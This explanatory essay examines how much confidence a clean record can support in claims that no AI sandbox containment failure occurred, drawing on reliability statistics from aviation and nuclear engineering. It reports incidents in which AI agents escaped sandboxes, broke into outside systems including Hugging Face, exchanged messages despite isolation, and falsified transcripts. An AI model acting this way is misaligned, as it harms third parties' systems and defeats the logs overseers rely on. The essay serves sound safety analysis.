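# Quantifying confidence that no AI containment failure occurred

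## What a claim of no containment failure asserts

AI developers test their models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems. A containment failure occurs when an AI system reaches or acts on systems outside the boundary its operators meant to enforce, whether it broke the boundary or found it open. A negative containment claim is a statement that no such failure, or none beyond those listed, occurred in a stated period and set of runs. Anthropic made such a claim in September 2026. Four incidents had come to light in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during a run, and found "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

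To judge that statement, a reader has to know which runs it covers, what counted as a failure, and how sensitive the search was. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that was recorded and included in the search. The 481 million transcripts are the numerator of that share, and the denominator is the number that should have been included. Anthropic's wording sets a threshold of severity, so the statement could be true even if any number of milder failures occurred. Sensitivity is the probability that a search finds a failure that is present in the material searched. A search with low sensitivity will usually find nothing, whether or not there was a failure to find.

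Medicine has had the same problem with statements like "no serious adverse effects were seen". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for reviewers of drug trials, advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. For AI evaluations, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that even a report of zero errors in a stated number of tests means little without the sampling rule, the behaviour tested and the criterion for an error.

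### Attempts, crossings and harm

By design, the definition of containment failure does not depend on how the system got out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) contrasts its own cases, in which a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open, with a case at OpenAI, in which the models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape. This difference matters much less for judging whether containment held than for deciding what to repair, since in both kinds of case the operators wrongly believed they had sealed the environment.

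Some cases are borderline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it crossed no barrier to get there. Whether this was a containment failure depends on what narrower limits, if any, the institute meant to enforce, and reasonable people could disagree. Anthropic left the episode out of the September assessment to study it separately.

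An attempt to cross a boundary, a crossing, and harm outside the boundary are separate events. All three occurred at OpenAI within about nine weeks in 2026. According to OpenAI's later technical report, on 8 May an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools) tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server for software packages. By 26 May, agents had succeeded by a similar method. Between 11 and 13 July, after OpenAI had closed some routes and agents had found a new one, agents broke into production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. In mid-June, OpenAI could therefore have correctly denied any break-in at Hugging Face's production systems, but it would have been wrong to deny that any agent had reached the internet.

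So a claim that "nothing happened" needs to specify what did not happen. A claim of no harm is the easiest to satisfy, because it can hold even if the boundary is open, provided no agent has yet used the opening to do damage. A claim of no attempts is much harder to satisfy. Failed attempts show that the boundary held when something tested it, so a record with no crossings and no attempts is weaker evidence about the boundary than one with failed attempts and no crossings.

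### Claims about the past and claims about the future

Anthropic's statement about its 481 million transcripts is a retrospective claim, about what has already happened. The same document contains a prospective claim that the misaligned behaviours in the incidents are "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. This second claim is a forecast, though it is about behaviour and not strictly about containment.

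The retrospective claim can be true while the prospective claim is false. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs will get through 100 runs without failing about 90% of the time, and the retrospective claim about those 100 runs would then be true. A past failure makes the retrospective claim permanently false, but the prospective claim may still be true if the operators have since fixed the flaw that allowed it.

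The prospective claim could rest on a structural argument or on failure-free operation. A structural argument is an argument from design, proof or configuration that a failure cannot happen, for example because the models have no route to the internet. Failure-free operation is a run of demands or hours in which no failure was observed. Both were misleading in Anthropic's incidents. The company and its evaluation partner thought that the test machines had no internet access, and the models' prompts stated this. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not noticed, so they raised no alarm.

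### Demands and the probability of failure

Safety engineers describe failure-free operation in terms that go back to protection systems, such as those that shut down a reactor. A demand is one occasion on which a system is called on to work and could fail. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its real use. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) define the pfd relative to a distribution of inputs, which describes how often each input occurs. Because the pfd depends on this distribution, which engineers call the operational profile, the same program can have a different pfd in a different job.

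It is not obvious what should count as a demand on a sandbox. It could be every run, or only those runs in which an agent tries to escape. Suppose an operator has 100,000 runs without an escape, and an agent tried to escape in 50 of them. The operator has 100,000 demands for estimating how often a run ends in an escape, but only 50 for estimating how well the sandbox resists an attempt.

### The rule of three

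Suppose that a system has met n demands and none ended in failure. If its pfd is p and the demands are independent, it survives each with probability 1 − p and all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less probable the clean record. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

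Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6.

With n = 1,000, the exact bound is 0.00299, or one failure in about 334 demands. With n = 100,000, it is 0.00002996, or one in about 33,400. These are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true pfd may be far lower, or zero. Still, a clean record of 1,000 demands is compatible with about 3,000 failures over a further million demands, and a clean record of 100,000 is compatible with about 30.

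The rule also gives the number of trials a test needs. For AI safety tests, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that excluding a harm rate of one in 100 at the 95% level takes 299 trials without harm. Existing sets of a few hundred prompts are large enough for that. The required number grows in inverse proportion to the rate, and Kaur finds that current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small for rare and catastrophic harms.

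### What the 95% means

The 95% in the rule describes the method. If a system's true pfd lies above the bound, the chance of a clean record of that length is less than one in 20. The 95% is not the probability, given such a record, that the pfd lies below the bound. People often confuse the two. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain they can be that an interval contains the true value.

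To get a probability that the claim is true, an assessor needs a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to the possible values of the pfd before seeing the record. Bayes' theorem revises these probabilities according to how likely the record would be under each value, and the revised probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose a sandbox is either sealed or has a hole through which one run in 1,000 escapes. After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% bound is just below one in 1,000, so the rule of three excludes the hole. From the same runs, using Bayes' theorem, an assessor who began at even odds gives the hole a probability of about 5%, while one who began 90% sure of a hole, because last month's sandbox had one, gives it 31%.

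*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior can matter. In its example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. If the prior instead reflects the known risk of the old agent, 15 reactions per 10,000 patients, the value that the assessor is 95% sure the rate does not exceed drops to 0.11%. A uniform prior, which treats every rate between zero and one as equally likely, gives about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. But it also assigns a probability of one half to most patients reacting badly, which nobody believed. Other priors that statisticians regard as noninformative give a figure close to zero.

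Engineers often use "confidence" for the posterior probability. Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim holds. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, explicitly treat confidence as the assessor's own degree of belief. They use the pfd to express uncertainty in the world and confidence to express uncertainty in our beliefs about it. They calculate that 4,602 demands without failure support a pfd below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. A uniform prior yields that number, while the confidence bound needs 4,603 demands. This near-agreement explains why using the two meanings interchangeably causes so little trouble in practice, but it holds only while the uniform prior fairly describes what the assessor believes.

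### What the rule assumes

The rule of three requires that the demands are independent and represent real use, that the system does not change, and that someone sees every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance partly because assessors kept meeting clients who wanted to put their hours of failure-free operation into the formula while ignoring these conditions.

For past operation to be representative, they require future inputs to have an identical distribution, not just a similar one. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs that never appears in the operating history. A new user whose inputs match that history except for occasionally including this combination will see failures that the statistics gave no reason to expect. This condition is hard to meet for AI agents because the range of situations an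 agent can encounter is so large and hard to sample. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, and the company calls building representative evaluations an open research problem.

Runs are not independent when a hidden condition affects many of them at once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which a single unseen variable determines whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds or every attempt fails. A sandbox's network configuration is very close to being such a variable. A thousand runs in one sandbox with its network connection correctly closed provide little evidence about the next sandbox, where somebody may have left the connection open.

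Agents can also link their runs themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, in the OpenAI incident, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages and files, so that what one agent discovered was available to the rest. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how retaining progress in this way limits what a record of failed attempts can show. They consider a dangerous task of four steps, with ten recorded attempts at each step and no successes. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, their analytic bound shows, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in a campaign of up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps each step it has gained, the same record supports that claim only for campaigns of up to 10 attempts.

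AI developers replace or retrain their models every few months, and the test environment can affect the new ones. Some of the agents in OpenAI's July incident ran on a model that the company had trained during the weeks when the unintended internet access existed. The clean runs by earlier models came from different systems, which had not had the same opportunity to learn that a way out might exist.

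A claim of no containment failure depends most on the last condition. The n in 3/n counts demands that did not fail, but an operator can count only demands on which nobody saw a failure, and an agent may be able to influence the available evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, and that its datasets had missed a small fraction of the activity related to the attack. Each missed failure is counted as a success, which makes the bound too low. If the search cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, further clean runs cannot bound how often that kind occurs.

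## Why testing alone cannot certify flight-control software

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures of flight-critical systems in airliners to be "extremely improbable". According to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), the agency defines this as not expected within the life of a model's whole fleet, and engineers in practice take it to mean 10^-9 per hour, or one failure in a billion flight hours.

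This requirement is reasonable for a fleet, though it may look excessive for one aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that 1,000 aircraft meeting the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many critical systems, each of which adds risk.

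Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, published a similar analysis in the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both papers concluded that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets the requirement, even if it does.

### How long a test would have to run

The rule of three works for hours as well as for demands. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). After t hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is therefore about 3/t. A bound of 10^-9 per hour requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even the fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example, whose figures imply roughly 3,300 flight hours per aircraft a year, would need 900 years to fly that many hours.

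Butler and Finelli use a stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of 10^10 hours. If ten copies are tested at once, usually the most a budget allows, the expected wait for the first failure is 114,155 years. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years. A single failure also does little to distinguish a good system from one ten times worse. To keep the chances of accepting the worse system or rejecting the good one to a few per cent, they would wait for three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

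### Why a clean record gives only even odds

Littlewood and Strigini wanted to find the probability that software will keep working, given that it has worked so far. Suppose software with an unknown failure rate λ has run for t hours without failing. With a uniform prior on λ, the posterior is proportional to the probability of running that long without failure, e^(−λt). Normalizing this gives a density of t × e^(−λt).

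For any given λ, the chance of surviving another t0 hours is e^(−λt0). Averaging this over the posterior, with λ running from zero to infinity, gives:

∫ e^(−λt0) × t × e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + t0).

Software that has run for some time without failure has a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

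Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is "rather unrealistic". It gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour as much weight as a rate between zero and one. They therefore also consider an assessor who has good reason to trust the software and wants to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test, that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor has to be 46% sure of this before the test, which adds only four percentage points.

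The test adds so little because this assessor already gave the software a 92% chance of passing it. An assessor who gave it a 50% chance could move from 25% to 50% confidence after the same result, so the test's value depends on the prior more than the example suggests. But hardly anyone would submit flight-control software for certification while expecting it to fail within 1,000 hours. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) still describes the problem as hard, and handles the choice of prior by stating only a few beliefs and assuming the worst case consistent with them.

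### Reliability growth models

Developers usually fix each fault as it appears rather than test an unchanged program for thousands of hours, so the program gets better during testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the history of failures and repairs to predict how reliable the latest version is without testing it again from the start.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data in an earlier NASA experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, their target requires a chance of about 2.8 × 10^-15. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.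 These estimates assume that the trend holds many orders of magnitude beyond the data.

Testing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

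Most growth models assume that every repair works, or that the bad ones average out, but a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in a repair except by running the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. The even-chance result then applies again, with t counted from the last repair.

### Accelerated testing

Testers can compress years of operation into a shorter test if they can feed inputs to the software faster than it would receive them in use. Butler and Finelli show that the expected test time equals the time per test divided by the permitted probability of failure per input. A system that receives few inputs can therefore have a fairly high failure probability per input and still meet its target. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing,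 and one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. A flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years.

They saw little hope of speeding up the testing. Designers of real-time systems tend to use the computer's full capacity, which leaves little room to run the software faster, and checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

The number of test hours required is the most dated part of the 1993 case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computers have made it feasible to simulate very extensive testing. A million emulated copies would complete three billion hours in about four months. But as the number of hours stops being the obstacle, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether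 the oracle, the program that checks the outputs, detects wrong outputs.

### Independently written versions

Engineers protect against hardware breakdowns by installing several copies of a part. Copying a program also copies its bugs, so in N-version programming separate teams each write a version from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the versions produce.

If the versions fail independently, the system fails far less often than any single version. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions, a rate that testing can measure. With independence, two or more would fail together about three times in 10^12 executions. At one execution a second, the system would have about a one in 10^8 chance of failing in an hour. They calculate that without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

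Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the 241 results from each run with those of a heavily tested reference program.

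Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 127 times. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, about 100 standard deviations more than independence predicts. On two of them, eight programs failed at once.

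About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so common teaching at one of them does not explain the result. Littlewood and Strigini give a more general explanation, which is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers working independently tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

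Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual programming and inadequate testing. In their 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had lower failure rates than any that Avizienis's group had published. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It used a development method close to the one the critics preferred, and it also found that the programs did not fail independently. The NASA evidence is the strongest part of their reply because it directly answers the objection about method.

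Voting still reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. Single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and groups of three failed on about 40. But the published failure counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on only about one input per million.

AI-written code shows the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using different models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the worst groups still failed 419 times, because a vote cannot correct an error that most of the group shares. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence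 in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting achieved less than half the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and failures overlapped more on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones.

These experiments do not rule out a better method that produces versions that fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could confirm such independence at the level required. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10^10 hours. The true rate might instead be once in 10^7 hours, but a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failures in either case. So although experiments can refute independence in moderately reliable software, they cannot establish it in software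 reliable enough for flight control.

### Service records and certification by process

Some software is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for this came from running very many copies for a long time, so nobody had it when deciding whether to install the first ones.

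A developer's past success with the same methods also gives too little confidence in a new flight-control system. If all n earlier products succeeded and the assessor began with a uniform prior on the success rate, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten give only 92%. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Improving a trusted product in small steps helps, but in some large systems repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

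Aviation authorities responded by not requiring developers to estimate the probability of software errors. The industry's guidelines for airborne software stated that available methods of estimating this probability "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. Under these guidelines, developers were to follow and document good practice instead. Britain's aviation regulator certified the Airbus A320, even though *Design for Validation* quotes the regulator's head of avionics conceding that the regulator could not verify a claim about the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level".

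Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable product. By 2011, some people cited their argument to defend the regulators, reasoning that nobody can fairly demand an impossible demonstration. Others rejected probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini replied that even the dispute over which practices make accidents rarer is a dispute about probabilities. Ladkin (2005) thought it best to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

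These positions are compatible. Testing can support moderate claims, and Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any fixed numerical limit. The lowest failure rate an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the testing budget.

### What changes with AI agents

AI developers can run agents far more times than aircraft engineers could ever run test flights. If a developer had as many runs as Anthropic searched, and all of them were clean and met every condition of the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate would be about six per billion runs. Sample size is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was for flight control, at least for claims about a single run.

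Making test conditions representative is a larger problem for AI containment than for flight-control software, partly because agents can search for weaknesses, as OpenAI's did. A weakness that random tests would almost never hit may therefore come up regularly in use.

Imperfect detection also limits how much confidence more runs can add. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a sandbox has a hole through which agents regularly escape, and a separate 5% chance that the logs would not show such escapes. Enough clean runs will practically rule out a hole that the logs would show. The probability of a hole that they would not show is then about 1.2%, and it stays there however many more clean runs the operator collects. To reduce it, the operator has to improve the logs or find other evidence that the sandbox is sealed.

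For traditional critical systems, that other evidence comes largely from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider AI models too opaque to be understood this way. They recommend surrounding a model with simpler, conventionally engineered systems that guard against its failures. A sandbox can be one of these guards, so engineers may be able to use its design as evidence even though they cannot use the design of the model inside it.

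## How design evidence and testing combine for nuclear reactor protection

A reactor protection system shuts a nuclear reactor down when measurements such as temperature or pressure leave their safe range. Demands on the system may be rare, so engineers usually state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand (pfd) rather than a failure rate per hour. At Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in England, the required pfd was modest enough for testing to add useful evidence to what engineers knew about the design.

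Sizewell B has two protection systems. According to Welbourne (1992), each has four redundant channels and acts when two of the four agree. One faulty channel can therefore neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. The primary system runs on computers and protects against every fault the plant's design has to allow for. The secondary system has no computers and covers fewer faults, which a minister's written answer to the British Parliament described as the "less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

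### The claim for the software

The primary system was originally required to have a pfd no worse than 10^-4. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. That evidence included the quality of the development process, some testing, and static analysis, which examines code without running it. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 10^-3 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the secondary system. The regulators accepted the new figure based on how the software had been built and analysed. Engineers ran extensive tests, with demands representative of real use, only after the regulators had licensed the reactor. Those tests supported 10^-3 directly.

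After n demands without a failure, the 99% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 4.6/n. Showing that the pfd is no higher than 10^-3 therefore takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, and the original figure of 10^-4 would have taken about 46,000. A reactor that needed its protection once a year would take 4,600 years to produce even the smaller number, so engineers have to simulate the demands.

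According to Bishop and colleagues, nobody involved in the licensing stated how confident the assessor was in 10^-3, how confident the regulator had to be, or what to do with the remaining doubt when the figure went into the calculation for the whole plant. At one stage, people seemed to reason that since they were fairly confident of 10^-4, they could claim 10^-3 and treat it as certain. A study group set up after the licensing discussed a requirement to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", modelled on the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. Bishop and colleagues reported in 2011 that nobody had taken up the suggestion.

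### What a small doubt does to a claim

Whether the informal reasoning at Sizewell was sound depends on how much the doubt can matter. Suppose an assessor states a single belief, that the pfd is at most y with probability 1 − x. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of all the values the pfd might have, weighted by how probable the assessor thinks them. This average is highest if the pfd equals y whenever the claim is true and equals 1 whenever it is false:

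(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.01 and y = 10^-3, this comes to 0.01099. An assessor who is 99% confident of a pfd of 10^-3 can therefore guarantee only that the chance of failure on the next demand is at most 1.1%, eleven times the claimed figure. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt. Strengthening the claim to 10^-6 at the same confidence would lower the bound only to 1.0%, while reducing the doubt about the original claim to 0.1% would lower it to 0.2%. The Sizewell reasoning works in principle, but Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor would need to be 99.91% confident of a pfd of 10^-4 before treating 10^-3 as certain.

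In the worst case, the system fails on every demand. A single success rules this out, so the bound on the chance of failure improves quickly with testing. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005, or 0.05%. Before any tests, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1.05%. After 50 demands without failure, it is at most 0.057%, close to the original 0.05%.

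However, running more tests does not reduce doubt about the tests themselves. Bishop and colleagues' calculation assumes that the oracle never misses a failure and that the test demands match real use. If an assessor is 95% sure after 4,603 clean demands that both assumptions hold, and knows nothing about the pfd if either is false, confidence in a pfd of 10^-3 is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. The upper bound on the probability of failure on the next demand is then about 6%, and more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 5%. A longer clean record could even lower confidence, because an oracle that misses failures is more likely than a good one to produce such a record. For a containment claim, the logs and the search of them serve as the oracle, so this part of the doubt concerns coverage and sensitivity.

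### Adding a clean record to a prior belief

An assessor who knows the design will usually have some belief about the probability of failure on demand (pfd) before testing starts, but can rarely give a probability for every possible value. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

In the simplest case, the assessor states one prior belief, a probability θ that the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most ε. This ε is an engineering goal stricter than the target p that the tests have to support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) sets out the least favourable prior. That prior follows partly from the fact that a system with pfd q passes n demands with probability (1 − q)^n, so a record without failures favours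 lower values of q.

Before testing, θ is the probability that the chance of failure per test lies between zero and ε. A clean record of n tests supports this range least if all of that probability is concentrated at ε, which gives the range a weight of θ(1 − ε)^n after the tests.

The remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies on values above ε. Any of it between ε and p would count towards the claim, so the worst case puts all of it just above p. A system that only just misses the target is the hardest bad system to expose. The weight there is (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n.

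Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor can have in the target after n demands without failure:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose θ = 0.9, ε = 10^-5 and p = 10^-4, and the assessor wants 99% confidence. The odds must rise from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, an elevenfold increase. Each clean demand multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), or about 1.00009, so the assessor needs ln 11 / ln 1.00009, or about 26,600, clean demands. Without the prior belief the number was 46,000, so the design evidence replaces about 19,400 demands.

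Weaker beliefs save fewer tests. The assessor needs about 41,600 demands at θ = 0.7 and about 51,100 at θ = 0.5, which is more than the 46,000 needed with no stated belief. The 46,000 figure assumes a uniform prior, which gives most of the probability to systems so bad that a handful of tests would expose them, whereas the conservative prior puts all the doubt where it is hardest to remove by testing. In this example, stating the belief saves tests only if θ exceeds about 61%.

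The belief must also be stricter than the target, because if ε equals p, the two weights shrink at the same rate and confidence stays at θ however many tests the system passes. Bishop and colleagues' bound has a similar limit, since it can never fall below the assessor's initial y. To avoid this, they suggest that the assessor could state a second belief about a much smaller pfd, though people are notoriously bad at judging such extremes. The assessor could instead give some probability to the system having no faults.

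### The probability of perfection

In this literature, a system is perfect if it will never have the failure in question, however long it runs, even if it has other flaws. The probability of perfection is the assessor's probability that the system has no fault that could ever cause that failure. Perfection corresponds to ε = 0 in the formula above. Salako and Zhao describe an assessor who is 70% confident that a reactor protection system has no faults. If the tests are independent, the formula gives 99% confidence in a pfd of 10^-4 after about 37,500 failure-free demands.

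Perfection can be easier to believe in than a tiny pfd because the two claims rest on different reasoning. Bishop and colleagues contrast two experts. One thinks a system is too complex to be correct but is confident that it will hardly ever fail, while the other thinks a simple, formally checked system may be completely correct. They expect real experts to be more comfortable with the second judgement. A claim of perfection also still holds when the same kinds of demand occur in a different mix, whereas a pfd depends on how often each kind occurs.

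Perfection is also closer to what people often want to know, which is whether a system will get through its whole life without failing. In an example from *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015), 99% confidence of surviving 100 demands requires a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 10^-4. Surviving 10,000 demands with the same confidence requires about 10^-6, whereas a 99% probability of perfection gives at least 99% confidence for a life of any length.

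#### Surviving as long again

Under a uniform prior, software that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running as long again without failure. That chance is higher if the prior includes some probability that the software is perfect, meaning free of faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that, for a given probability of perfection θ, the least favourable prior for future survival gives every imperfect version of the system the same probability of failure on demand, q. The remaining step is to find the q that makes future survival least likely.

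Let s = (1 − q)^n be the chance that an imperfect system survives n demands. It survives 2n with probability s^2, while a perfect system always survives. Given that the system has survived n demands, its chance of surviving n more is therefore:

[θ + (1 − θ)s^2] / [θ + (1 − θ)s].

If s is close to 1, even an imperfect system will probably survive the second run. If s is close to zero, an imperfect system would almost certainly have failed in the first. The worst case lies between. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

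(1 − θ)s^2 + 2θs − θ = 0, and therefore s = √θ/(1 + √θ).

At that point the chance of survival equals 2s, so the guaranteed minimum is 2√θ/(1 + √θ). This is 97% for θ = 0.9 and 83% for θ = 0.5. A θ of only 1/9 guarantees a 50% chance, which is what the uniform prior gave.

The guarantee is stronger for predictions shorter than the record, and it weakens towards θ as they get longer. Strigini and Povyakalo mention a protection system that has passed 1,000 test demands and is expected to face 100 in its lifetime. With θ = 0.9, its chance of handling all 100 without failure is at least 99.6%.

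These bounds depend on having found the worst prior, and a prior that looks pessimistic may actually be optimistic. If the assessor assumes that an imperfect system has a pfd of 1, the first success proves the system perfect. A uniform prior on the pfd of an imperfect system has a similar effect. It looks pessimistic because it implies, before testing, that such a system fails on half of all demands on average. But after 1,000 clean demands, with θ = 0.5, it gives a 99.95% chance of surviving another 1,000, while the worst-case bound is only 83%.

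#### Why the record need not raise θ

The clean record need not make perfection more probable. Under the prior used in the derivation, the probability of perfection rises from θ to √θ, or from 90% to 95% when θ is 0.9. But that prior is the worst case for predicting survival, and another is worse for judging perfection. If an imperfect system would fail once in a trillion demands, it would pass 1,000 tests almost as surely as a perfect one, so the result could not distinguish them and the probability of perfection would stay at 90%.

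The assessor can still be more confident about the next 1,000 demands, because the system will probably handle them whether it has no fault or one that very rarely causes failures. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have been exposed already. A clean record can therefore support the claim that the system will probably last as long again without supporting the claim that it has no fault. Likewise, an AI developer can find no escape in a long record without having support for the claim that the sandbox has no hole.

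Zhao and colleagues tried to improve on this by letting the assessor state one more belief, the probability that the pfd is above zero but below some value. Suppose the assessor gives 50% to perfection, 40% to a nonzero pfd below 10^-4 and 10% to anything worse. Enough demands without a failure will eliminate the last 10%, but in the worst case the 40% belongs to values that testing cannot distinguish from zero. The probability of perfection then cannot rise above 0.5/0.9, or 56%. Zhao and colleagues judged results of this kind too conservative to be of much practical interest. They suggest that the assessor examine the priors behind such results and rule out any unbelievable ones before seeing the test data, so that the data do not influence the choice.

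### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

At Sizewell B, the reactor shuts down if either protection system calls for it, so it fails to shut down only if both systems fail on the same demand. Engineers cannot multiply the two systems' probabilities of failure on demand to get the probability that both fail, because the systems may tend to fail on the same demands, as independently written programs do.

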